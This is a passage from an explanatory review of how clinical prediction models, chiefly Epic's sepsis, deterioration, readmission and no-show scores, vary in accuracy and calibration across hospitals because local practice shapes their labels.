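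Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, because those scores vary too much. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, so these patients count as neither caught nor missed. If they counted as missed, the threshold that caught 60% of cases at Michigan would have caught 42%, and the one at Emory would have caught 54%. Hospitals differ in how quickly they draw and process blood, which partly determines the share of sepsis patients without a usable score.

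Version 1 ran silently on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%, and version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. But the two versions differed in model type, training label and use of local data, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. It also slightly favours version 2, which was trained on the same definition of sepsis that the researchers used to evaluate both models.

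Because all four sites retrained version 2, the study can't show what local training added. Tufts Medicine, which has three hospitals in the Boston area, allows a rough comparison because it ran Epic's general version without local training. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 there over 31,951 hospitalisations, which is within the range of the retrained sites. At Mass General Brigham, the retrained model had an AUROC of 0.89. The two studies counted scores differently, so the gap of 0.03 may not be due to retraining alone. The comparison does suggest that much of the improvement over version 1 came from the new model and label, which every customer gets.

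Wong and colleagues think the model's performance varies between sites mainly because the patients differ. Sepsis that begins outside hospital is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a stay, and the model did best where more cases began in the emergency department. It did worse at Michigan and Oregon, whose data come only from specialist referral centres, where patients are more complex and stay longer. As with version 1, long stays probably also raised the highest scores of patients without sepsis, because patients who stay longer are scored more times. The typical patient had 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth.

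### The fairness audit

The researchers also compared incidence, scores and AUROC by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found that the model's performance followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no major departures.

AUROCs calculated within each group can miss differences between groups at a shared threshold. At a threshold of 25, the model at Tufts caught 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 and 67% in those over 69. It also flagged about a third of the older patients without sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% of the younger ones.

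The audit also depends on the label. At each of the four systems, Black patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria less often than White patients, at 45% to 61% of the White rate by the published counts. Black patients may have been younger or may have come to the emergency department more often for minor complaints. Doctors may also have ordered fewer cultures and antibiotics for Black patients than for equally ill White patients. In that case the model would learn the lower rate, and an audit against the same label would find nothing wrong, as happened when researchers compared the care-management score with cost.

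### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues ran their retrained model from March to August 2024 without showing clinicians its scores. They then compared the scores from 198,494 encounters with three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, and the Medicare and CDC definitions that the Michigan researchers had drawn on for version 1. US hospitals report the quality of their sepsis care using the Medicare measure, SEP-1, while the CDC's Adult Sepsis Event is for tracking sepsis across the population.

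The table includes the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises PPV across all levels of sensitivity. For a model that does no better than chance, the AUPRC equals the share of patients with the condition.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| When sepsis begins | First culture or antibiotic | Two abnormal signs of inflammation, with organ dysfunction | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction |
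| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Calibration error | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The patients and scores are the same in every column, yet one definition gives two and a half times as many cases as another. The model learned from Sepsis-3 labels but was best at ranking SEP-1 cases. One likely reason is that SEP-1 relies on abnormal vital signs and white-cell counts, which the model uses as inputs. SEP-1 cases are also severe, with more than a fifth of these patients dying in hospital.

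Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model performed best for Sepsis-3, which had the highest AUPRC, but AUPRC rises with prevalence and Sepsis-3 was the most common of the three sepsis definitions. Compared with a model with no predictive ability, the AUPRC was about 8 times as high for Sepsis-3, 13 times as high for SEP-1 and 6 times as high for the Adult Sepsis Event.

The AUROC of 0.89 also depends heavily on which patients are in the data. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Among patients whom the emergency department admitted, the AUROC was 0.75 for Sepsis-3 and 0.69 for the Adult Sepsis Event. A hospital that wants alerts for its inpatients should expect an AUROC closer to these. The mix of patients may also explain some of the variation in AUROC among the four health systems. The median encounter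 lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROC was 0.90 or higher, but about a day at Michigan and Oregon.

Chart reviews give some idea of how closely the definitions match a doctor's judgment. According to *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance*, the Adult Sepsis Event finds 70% of true cases, and 70% of the cases it marks are real. A Swedish program that applies Sepsis-3 to electronic records found 89% of true cases, and 88% of those it marked were real. It found 79% of the cases that began in hospital.

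Both definitions depend on treatment. According to *Sepsis in silico*, the Adult Sepsis Event requires a blood culture order and four days of antimicrobial drugs. It also counts starting a drug that raises blood pressure as a sign of organ dysfunction. Patients whom doctors consider too frail for intensive care are therefore less likely to qualify, however ill they are.

### Why a score of 60 is not a 60% risk

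Epic presented the first version's score as a percentage chance of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on their own patients, but they state that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

The reported calibration error is the expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping patients by score and averaging the gaps between each group's average score and its observed frequency of sepsis. An error of 0.05 is large for a condition as rare as sepsis. A model that gave every patient a score of zero would have had errors of about 0.03 for Sepsis-3, 0.01 for SEP-1 and 0.02 for the Adult Sepsis Event, all lower than the real model's.

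Dutta and colleagues take the lowest error, for Sepsis-3, as a sign of better agreement with that definition, but a simpler explanation fits the numbers equally well. For each definition, incidence plus calibration error is about 0.08 (0.05 + 0.03, 0.07 + 0.01 and 0.06 + 0.02). This would happen if the average score was about 8 and the scores were too high in every group. Sepsis-3 would then have the smallest error only because it counts the most cases.

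Part of the excess comes from summarising a hospital stay by its highest score. Suppose a patient's risk is 5% on arrival, rises to 20% during a fever and falls to 3% the next day. Each forecast could be correct, but using only the highest one counts the patient as a 20% risk. Across many patients, the average highest score will exceed the frequency of sepsis even if the forecasts made every 15 minutes are well calibrated.

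That doesn't account for all of it. If forecasts are correct at each moment, at least 37% of patients whose score reaches 37 should go on to develop sepsis after first reaching it. At Emory, 25% did. At MetroHealth, 20% of patients who reached 35 did, and in Oregon, 26% of those who reached 29 did. At Mass General Brigham, the PPV never exceeded 50%, even at thresholds that few patients reached.

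Developers often give extra weight to the few positive cases when they train a model for a rare event, which raises all the scores. Epic shares its full development details only with customers, so outsiders can't tell whether it does this. A hospital could recalibrate the scores into probabilities without retraining the model. A later section examines this approach for an intensive-care model. Each recalibrated score would estimate a patient's chance of meeting one definition of sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, a score that corresponded to a 20% chance of meeting Sepsis-3 would correspond to a much lower chance of meeting SEP-1.

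### Many scores for one patient

Doctors see alerts one at a time, but most studies evaluate sepsis models using a single score per hospitalisation. Tuttle and colleagues compared evaluation by alert with evaluation by hospitalisation at Tufts, on data from August to October 2024. The model ran without showing its alerts to clinicians. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospitalisations.

The usual analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients without sepsis. The AUROC was 0.86, and 14.5% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. The second analysis used the highest score from the previous two hours, at every hour of the stay, to predict whether sepsis would follow within eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

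They attribute the difference to how the first method selects scores. It uses the time sepsis began to choose which scores to count, and it discards false alerts that patients with sepsis had earlier in their stay. Patients without sepsis also had little time to trigger a false alert, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

Other studies that scored every prediction did not find such a large drop. The four retrained systems had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, and the AUROC at Mass General Brigham was 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Local training may explain part of the gap, but the way AUROC was calculated probably matters too. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so they compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay. The other studies appear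 to have pooled predictions from all hours. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and alerts were far more common in the first two hours than later. A model can therefore raise its pooled AUROC by giving higher scores to new arrivals, but this does not help distinguish between two patients who arrived together.

Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for a few hours to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, block later alerts that would have come closer to onset.

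### Warnings before the first order

Version 1 ranked patients no better than chance at Michigan when Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors acted. Version 2 does much better. When Wong and colleagues excluded scores from after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. Among the patients version 2 correctly flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order.

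Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC under Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. This result was almost inevitable, because in their study Sepsis-3 begins at the first culture or antibiotic. The cutoff at the first lactate order is more informative, and there the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests sepsis was more common in that comparison. Some of the drop in AUROC may therefore come from a sicker and more uniform group of patients rather than the earlier cutoff.

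### What a hospital's own labels teach

Retraining a sepsis score at one hospital fits it to the doctors' diagnostic habits as well as to the patients. Suppose that among older patients who have sepsis and are confused but have no fever, the doctors suspect it and order cultures and antibiotics for only 40 of every 100. The records mark the other 60 as free of sepsis. Training on those records lowers the scores of confused patients without fever, even though an alert would be most useful for them. A general model trained at hospitals where doctors suspect sepsis in such patients more often would score them higher. If the hospital then tested both models against its own labels, the retrained one would look better.

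Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out sepsis that doctors never treated. To measure how much is missing, experts would have to read the charts of patients without the label, especially those with high scores. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 randomly chosen records, but only to confirm that their queries and definitions worked as intended.

Ordering habits can also change quickly. In July 2024, a shortage of blood culture bottles forced many US hospitals to ration them. One hospital network sent a memo to all staff and added an on-screen advisory. *Efficacy of a Multicenter Hospital Network's Approach to Enacting Blood Culture Stewardship* reports that blood cultures there fell without a rise in sepsis-related deaths. At two other hospitals, Ryder, Cawcutt and colleagues (2026), in *Are SEP-1 and blood culture stewardship at odds?*, found that compliance with the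 Medicare measure fell because staff did not take blood cultures from some patients who met its criteria. Skipping most of those cultures did no demonstrable harm. *Changes in observed bloodstream infection epidemiology during a single-set blood culture restriction* linked the restrictions at one institution to later antibiotic treatment as well as fewer cultures.

Because the Adult Sepsis Event requires a blood culture, rationing blood culture bottles lowers its recorded rate even if patients are just as ill. The shortage affects Sepsis-3 less, as Wong and colleagues applied it, because a culture of urine or another fluid also counts. The data from Emory (August and September 2024) and Tufts come entirely from after the shortage began, so their sepsis rates may be too low if those hospitals rationed bottles. Dutta and colleagues found no weekly drift in AUROC or AUPRC through the end of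 August, so any effect on Sepsis-3 labels at Mass General Brigham in the first weeks of the shortage was probably small.

### When alerts change the label

Once a model goes live, its alerts can influence the orders that define its label, as Ostermayer and colleagues acknowledged for version 1 in Houston. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* describes one hospital where, after electronic screening began, staff more often took cultures before giving antibiotics and more often gave antibiotics within the first hour. Most evidence of this kind is observational, and only one of the 22 emergency-department studies in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* was a randomised trial. But in the randomised trial at MetroHealth, one of the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, version 1's warnings led staff to give antibiotics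 earlier.

Alerts could make a model look more accurate by changing which patients meet the sepsis criteria. Suppose 350 of 10,000 patients would meet the Sepsis-3 criteria without any alerts. The model flags 1,050 patients, of whom 210 are among the 350, so its PPV is 20%. The alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for some of the other 840 who would not otherwise have received them, and 42 of these patients also have enough organ dysfunction to meet the criteria. The PPV rises to 24% and the sensitivity rises from 60% to 64%, though the model and the patients are the same.

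Alerts can also make an accurate model look inaccurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and drugs and the pressure never falls, the prediction counts as a false alarm. A sepsis alert also counts as a false alarm if it leads to treatment early enough to prevent organ dysfunction.

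Wong and colleagues recognise that their model's alerts may have inflated its accuracy, and give two reasons to think the effect was limited. The first is that sepsis rates after the switch did not differ significantly from earlier rates at any site. A comparison of 10,000 patients before and after could easily miss a rise like the one in the example above, from 3.5% to 3.9%. A comparison with 30,000 on each side would probably detect it, and all four sites had more than 30,000 encounters after the switch. A large effect in one direction is therefore unlikely. The evidence is weaker against two effects that cancel out. If alerts had created 42 labels and early treatment had prevented 42 others, the sepsis rate would not have changed.

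The second reason is that all four sites already used version 1 for live alerts and changed nothing else in their workflow. Replacing one alert with another should change doctors' behaviour less than introducing the first one did. That is reasonable for the switch itself, but the earlier sepsis rates came from years when alerts were already influencing orders. The historical records each site used for retraining probably include some of those years. If so, version 2 learned partly from labels that version 1's alerts had influenced.

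The silent runs are stronger evidence, because version 2 could not influence any orders during those runs. The retrained model at Mass General Brigham had an AUROC of 0.89 and a PPV of 20% at 60% sensitivity, and the general model at Tufts had an AUROC of 0.86. Both AUROCs are within the range of the four live sites. The hospitals differ in other ways, but the model's measured accuracy does not seem to depend mainly on its own alerts.

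The problem recurs each time the model is retrained. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts survival in patients with severe lung failure. Doctors withhold a form of life support from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. More of these patients then die, and when the developers update the model on the new data, its prediction for them drops from 9% to zero. The equivalent for sepsis would be patients whom the model never flags and doctors seldom test, and who are therefore rarely labelled in the next training set.

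Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a way to correct a live model's measured accuracy for the outcomes it prevents:

true PPV = observed PPV − (effect of the model on the outcome rate) ÷ (share of patients flagged)

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Twenty of them would have had a complication, but treatment prompted by the alerts prevents eight of these complications, so the observed PPV is 12%. The model lowered the complication rate among all patients by 0.8 percentage points and flagged 10% of them, so the true PPV is 0.12 + 0.008 ÷ 0.10, or 20%. In the researchers' simulations, the corrected figures were close to the true ones, while the uncorrected PPV was off by about 65% when alerts raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points.

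The method requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works, and hospital records can provide one only if they include every factor that influences both treatment and outcome. It also assumes one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's model makes a new one every 15 minutes. Sepsis labels add another problem because antibiotics are both the treatment and part of the label. The correction relies on the outcome a patient would have had without treatment, but a patient who receives no antibiotics cannot meet the Sepsis-3 definition.

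A hospital could instead withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients and measure the model's accuracy only on them. Ansari and colleagues consider this method accurate but ethically difficult once staff rely on the alerts. Balcarcel and colleagues favour randomly assigning whole units or hospitals to use a model or not, though such trials are slow and expensive. In either design, the alerts would not affect the labels of patients assigned to receive none, but those labels would still depend on which patients doctors chose to test and treat.

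## Length of stay, readmission and death as outcomes the hospital shapes

Hospitals can miss a case of sepsis because nobody suspected it, but they rarely record a death or a discharge date incorrectly. A model trained on these outcomes can still reflect local practice, because staff decisions help determine how long patients stay, whether they return and sometimes whether they survive. This can happen even when label sensitivity is perfect and an expert rereading every chart would find no errors.

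For a patient with recorded characteristics x, the chance of an outcome at a given hospital is an average over the kinds of care that the hospital might give:

P(outcome | x, hospital) = sum over each kind of care t of P(hospital gives t | x) · P(outcome | x, t)

Length of stay, readmission and death depend both on local practice and on how similar patients respond to a given type of care. That response may be much the same everywhere, but a model trained on one hospital's outcomes learns only the combined effect of the two.

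### Pneumonia and asthma

In the 1990s, a US research project tried to identify patients with pneumonia who could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods of predicting death, including logistic regression and neural networks. The data covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died in hospital. Among the roughly 30% of test patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

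*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project never tried its neural networks on patients. One of the project's other methods produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern, and nobody could inspect them to find out what else they had learned. The team chose logistic regression instead, although its AUROC on one dataset was 0.77, against 0.86 for the neural network.

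An invented example shows how this affects calibration. Suppose patients with both asthma and pneumonia have a 6% risk of death in intensive care, 12% on an ordinary ward and 20% at home. Hospital A sends 90% of them to intensive care and the rest to a ward, so 6.6% die. Hospital B sends 30% to intensive care and the rest to a ward, so 10.2% die. Both rates are well below the 20% risk at home. For these patients, a model trained at A would have a calibration intercept of about 0.5 at B, even if both hospitals recorded every death correctly.

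According to Lasko and colleagues, the model predicted patients' risk with hospital care, but its users wanted to know the risk without it. Cooper and colleagues had acknowledged this gap. They had data only on inpatients, so they explicitly assumed that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Testing this directly would require randomly assigning patients to hospital or home, which they considered unethical. They instead proposed giving the finished tool to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

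The inputs had a similar problem. They were the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, which a doctor deciding whether to admit someone does not yet have.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the same data with a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, so that doctors can see and edit what it has learned. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly because those patients also get earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers suggested removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

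Lasko and colleagues object that this edit patches the model without addressing the mistaken assumption. The edited model still predicts survival with hospital care for everyone else, and it is safer only for the conditions that somebody thought to check. The edit would also look like a mistake in an ordinary validation, because patients with asthma would still go to intensive care and survive. The edited model would overestimate their deaths, so its calibration would get worse.

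Whether a patient is labeled as having died can depend on the hospital's discharge practices. Cooper and colleagues counted patients as alive if the hospital had discharged or transferred them. With that label, a hospital that moves dying patients to a hospice has fewer deaths than a similar hospital that cares for them until they die.

### Long stays after aortic repair

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay*, built a model that estimates before surgery whether a patient will stay in hospital for more than 12 days. The patients have an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's largest artery, which surgeons repair from inside the blood vessel. The model uses age, diabetes, two blood measurements, the width of the aneurysm and two features that a neural network extracts from a CT scan. The researchers trained it on 556 patients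 at one hospital in Guangxi, in southern China, and tested it on 232 at another hospital in the region.

The model ranked patients almost as well at the second hospital (AUROC 0.958) as at the first (0.971), but its calibration was much worse. The calibration intercept rose from 0.005 to 1.633 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 2.361), and the slope fell from 1.007 to 0.859. The first hospital's figures look better than they should because they come from the patients used to fit the model, and fitting a logistic regression forces the intercept to 0 and the slope to 1 on its own data.

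An intercept of 1.633 multiplies the odds by about 5.1. If Hu and colleagues fixed the slope at 1 when they estimated the intercept, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to about 36% at the second hospital. If they estimated the slope and intercept together, it corresponds to about 44%. They do not specify in the article which method they used.

The error also affects how many long stays an alert threshold catches. Hu and colleagues suggest flagging patients whose predicted risk is at least 30%. This threshold caught 91% of long stays at the first hospital but only 73% at the second. At the second hospital, a predicted risk of 30% corresponded to a real risk of about 70%, so the threshold was much stricter than it appeared.

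Hu and colleagues attribute the longer stays at the second hospital to differences in care pathways, discharge policies or referral patterns. They add that the model has no information about family support or access to rehabilitation, and that the small sample could also have contributed. Policy is a plausible cause because the patients at the second hospital were slightly younger and otherwise similar on every characteristic the researchers compared, yet 35% of them stayed more than 12 days, against 21% at the first.

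The 12-day cutoff, the 75th percentile of stays at the two hospitals combined, makes the label very sensitive to small differences in discharge routine. At the second hospital, the median stay was 12 days and the 75th percentile was 13, so many patients went home within a day of the cutoff. If that hospital had discharged everyone one day earlier, its share of long stays would have fallen from 35% to 25% or less, with no change in patients' health.

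This also helps explain why the ranking was preserved. If a hospital keeps everybody a day longer, the sickest patients still stay the longest, and most of the error appears in the intercept. In the pneumonia data, by contrast, one group of patients received the extra care, which changed their place in the ranking.

The researchers did not recalibrate the model on the second hospital's patients, because they wanted a fair test of the original model and doubted that a correction fitted to that hospital would work at a third. They plan to collect 50 to 100 cases at each new hospital and adjust the intercept there. That may be too few. Even with 232 patients, the confidence interval for the intercept is so wide that a predicted risk of 10% could mean an actual risk anywhere from 22% to 54%. With 100 similar patients, the range would be roughly 16% to 63%.

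Whether the hospital's influence on the label is an error depends on what the prediction is for. A bed manager wants to know how long patients will stay under the hospital's discharge policy, so the model should reflect that policy. A surgeon who wants to know which patients will recover slowly needs a label that depends less on the policy. Hu and colleagues present the model as a tool for both purposes.

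### Heart failure at two Dutch hospitals

Calibration can also worsen between two hospitals that have nearly the same rate of the outcome. Van Maarschalkerwaart, Wierda and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of 30-day hospitalization in patients with worsening heart failure*, studied patients who came to a day clinic for intravenous diuretics, drugs that clear excess fluid. They built a logistic regression to predict who would need a hospital stay of more than 24 hours for heart failure within 30 days. They fitted it on 366 patients at a large urban teaching hospital (hospital A) and applied it to 127 patients at a regional hospital (hospital B). Both hospitals used the same treatment schedule, and 24.0% of patients at hospital A and 22.8% at hospital B had such a stay.

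At hospital B the AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.65, the calibration slope was 0.81 and the intercept was −0.53. The intercept appears to have been estimated together with the slope. The researchers had adjusted the model so that its average prediction was right at hospital A, so an intercept estimated on its own would be 0 there, but they report 0.09. With this slope and intercept, a prediction of 50% at hospital B corresponds to a real risk of about 37%, and a prediction of 24% to about 19%.

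The model must have predicted an average risk of roughly 30% to be that far off, since 22.8% of patients had the outcome. Hospital B's patients therefore looked sicker on the model's five inputs (age, kidney function, sodium, haemoglobin and a blood marker of heart strain) but went into hospital no more often. Doctors at B may have admitted patients less readily, or the patients may have differed in ways the inputs do not cover. The researchers mention differences in patients and subtle differences in procedure, but cannot tell which mattered.

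The paper calls this test exploratory because only 29 patients at hospital B had the outcome. By a standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC there runs from about 0.53 to 0.77, which includes hospital A's 0.73. The drop in AUROC could therefore be due to chance, and the calibration figures are also imprecise.

The model's results for age are a clearer sign that doctors' decisions had shaped the outcome. With each additional year of age, the odds of a hospital stay within 30 days fell by about 4%, but the odds of death within six months rose by about 4%. The researchers suggest that doctors had sent the frailest older patients straight to a ward, so only the healthier ones reached the day clinic. As with asthma, an earlier decision made a risk factor look protective. The label may add to the effect, because a patient who dies at home within 30 days counts as not having needed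 a hospital stay.

Some admissions may also reflect a doctor's caution. At hospital A, 27% of the patients who were admitted had a language barrier, compared with 21% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, but one of the researchers' explanations is that doctors prefer to admit patients they have trouble communicating with. Across published studies of this treatment, between 9% and 42% of patients later needed a hospital stay. The researchers attribute this range to differences in patient selection, protocols and logistics.

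### Epic's other scores

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pools the published tests of Epic's scores, covering 22 studies, more than 2.3 million patients and 34 sites. The table shows the five scores tested in more than one study.

| What the score predicts | Patient groups tested | Pooled AUROC | Range across groups | AUROC that Epic reported |
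|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (transfer to intensive care or death) | 15 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 11 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission within 30 days | 7 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 0.73 |
| Death (End-of-Life Care Index) | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointment | 2 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.77 |

The pooled result was below Epic's own figure for every score, though only slightly for deterioration. I², the share of variation in results that reflects real differences between groups rather than chance, was at least 93% for each one. In samples this large, even small differences between hospitals produce a high I², so the ranges are more informative. Most of the studies did not report calibration, so the review cannot show whether patients given a 20% risk of readmission were readmitted 20% of the time at any hospital.

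Transfer to intensive care depends on how many beds a hospital has and on its rules for filling them. One study in the review tested the deterioration score at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Death rates at the hospitals ranged from 1.7% to 3.0%, but the share of patients transferred to intensive care ranged from 1.3% to 5.5%. Two hospitals had the same death rate, 2.1%, but one transferred 1.3% of its patients and the other transferred 5.1%.

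The score also ranked patients less well at hospitals with more transfers. Its AUROC was 0.85 at the hospital with the fewest and 0.72 at the one with the most. The rank correlation between transfer rate and AUROC across all seven hospitals was −0.89, while the correlation between death rate and AUROC was only about −0.3. One explanation is that hospitals that transfer patients more readily send milder cases to intensive care, which are harder to tell apart from patients who stay on the ward. Hospitals with more transfers may also have more complicated patients, and seven hospitals are too few to settle the matter.

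The End-of-Life Care Index is a useful comparison because death over the following months does not depend on transfer rules. Its results also varied, and its pooled AUROC was 0.13 below Epic's figure. Two of the three groups included only cancer patients, who are more alike than the general population and so harder to rank by risk. Performance can vary even when local policy barely affects the label, and part of the variation in the other scores must also come from differences between patients.

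Readmission depends on the decision to send the patient home. Caruana and colleagues built a readmission model on almost 200,000 patients from a large hospital and found that age had little effect on its predictions. One reason they give is that doctors would not discharge most patients they expected back within a month. The label therefore mainly marks patients whose risk the doctors underestimated or could not reduce. In the United States, hospitals also face financial penalties for high readmission rates, which gives them a reason to keep some patients longer. That would lower the readmission rate and raise the number of long stays.

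Readmission rates also depend on how stays are counted. In that dataset a birth counted as a hospital stay, so a newborn who went home and came back within 30 days was a readmission. The dataset's readmission rate was 8.9%. In the studies that Patel and colleagues reviewed, the rate was 10.0% to 12.4% at three Duke hospitals and 5.1% at a hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland, where the AUROC was 0.69. A model calibrated to Duke's rate would overestimate risk in Lucerne unless its inputs accounted for the difference.

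In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, adding four socioeconomic measures to the models left the results across hospitals largely unchanged, even though patients' social circumstances might be expected to explain some of the differences between hospitals.

TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* quotes Epic's reply that most of the studies in the review tested its first-generation models. A spokesperson added that hospitals can now adapt some of the models to their own data, and that Epic already tells customers to validate locally. The first point is fair, and the retrained sepsis model did rank patients better than version 1. Retraining a deterioration score on a hospital's own transfers should likewise improve its agreement with that hospital's records. The model would also learn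 the hospital's threshold for intensive care, which helps staff planning beds but not a doctor who wants to know whether a patient is in danger.

### Missed appointments and overbooking

Patients miss appointments for reasons that have little to do with illness, such as transport and work, and a clinic's own arrangements also affect attendance. Clinics use predictions of attendance mainly to overbook. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model estimates each patient's chance of attending, and a second program then assigns appointment slots to minimise a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and overtime. The program may give two patients the same slot if the model predicts that one of them will not attend.

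Double-booking appointments requires calibrated probabilities. Suppose a clinic books two patients into one slot, and each has a predicted 50% chance of missing the appointment. If the predictions are right, both will turn up 25% of the time. If each patient's real chance of missing it is 30%, because the clinic sends better reminders than the one that supplied the training data, both will turn up 49% of the time.

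Overbooking also needs a score that ranks patients well. In the larger of the two studies of Epic's score that Patel and colleagues reviewed, 23% of patients at a Texas health system missed their appointment, and the AUROC was 0.58. If scores follow a bell curve of the same width among patients who attend and those who do not, a clinic that overbooked the tenth of patients with the highest scores would have found that only about a third of them stayed away. With Epic's reported AUROC of 0.77, over 60% would have.

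These errors harm the patients in shared slots. In the United States, Black patients are more likely to miss appointments or arrive late, which Shanklin and colleagues attribute to a long history of unequal access and lower incomes. A model can predict this accurately and still harm Black patients, because the scheduling program then puts them in the overbooked slots. INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release about a study by some of the same researchers, reports that Black patients can wait 30% longer than others. Checking calibration in each group would not detect this problem, as with the care-management score trained on cost.

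Overbooking can also change the label. Patients who have had long waits or poor treatment may stop coming, and Shanklin and colleagues warn of a loop in which people who miss appointments find it harder and less appealing to get care. When the clinic retrains the model, their absences will confirm the earlier predictions. The loop would be stronger if the clinic also recorded a missed appointment for patients who gave up and left the waiting room.

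Shanklin and colleagues recommend changing the scheduling program when the predictions are accurate. Removing inputs that correlate with race, such as postal code and income, would reduce the disparity but would usually make the predictions worse. The scheduling program could instead aim for equal waiting times for Black patients and other patients, or reserve a share of the good slots for patients with the highest predicted risk of absence. One approach the researchers tested eliminated the racial disparity and produced schedules about as efficient as those from the best existing methods.

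There is less evidence about what happens in clinics that overbook this way. *Using overbooking to manage no-shows in an Italian healthcare center* (Parente, Salvatore and colleagues, 2018) tested an overbooking algorithm partly on data from its use in practice. According to the literature review in *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an earlier study found that individual predictions reduced waiting when few patients were likely to be absent and reduced the cost of idle time when many were. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* describes a model intended for double booking in children's clinics, which had an AUROC of 0.90 for telehealth appointments.

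None of these studies tests Epic's score as a tool for overbooking. The review by Patel and colleagues does not cover the question either, because it excluded studies that focused on the effects of acting on a score. A clinic could get a first answer by computing the score for a few months without acting on it, then counting how many of the patients the clinic would have double-booked came to their appointments.

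## Chest X-ray classifiers that learned which hospital took the image

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed that models that read X-rays are exposed to local hospital habits, as are models that read orders and billing codes. An X-ray records the patient's body directly, but it also carries traces of the hospital that took it.

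### Three hospital systems

The researchers collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center in Maryland (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and Indiana University's patient-care network. Of these, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. They trained versions of a convolutional neural network, a type of model that learns visual patterns, on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai, and from both. They used the Indiana images only for external testing. The table shows the AUROC on patients whose images were not used in training.

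| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

Each model trained on one hospital's X-rays did worse at the other training hospital than at its own. The model trained on X-rays from both scored 0.931 on the pooled test, well above its score at either hospital alone. When the researchers set the threshold for each test to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, this model correctly cleared 71% of the patients without pneumonia in the pooled test, but only 45% at Mount Sinai and 23% at both NIH and Indiana.

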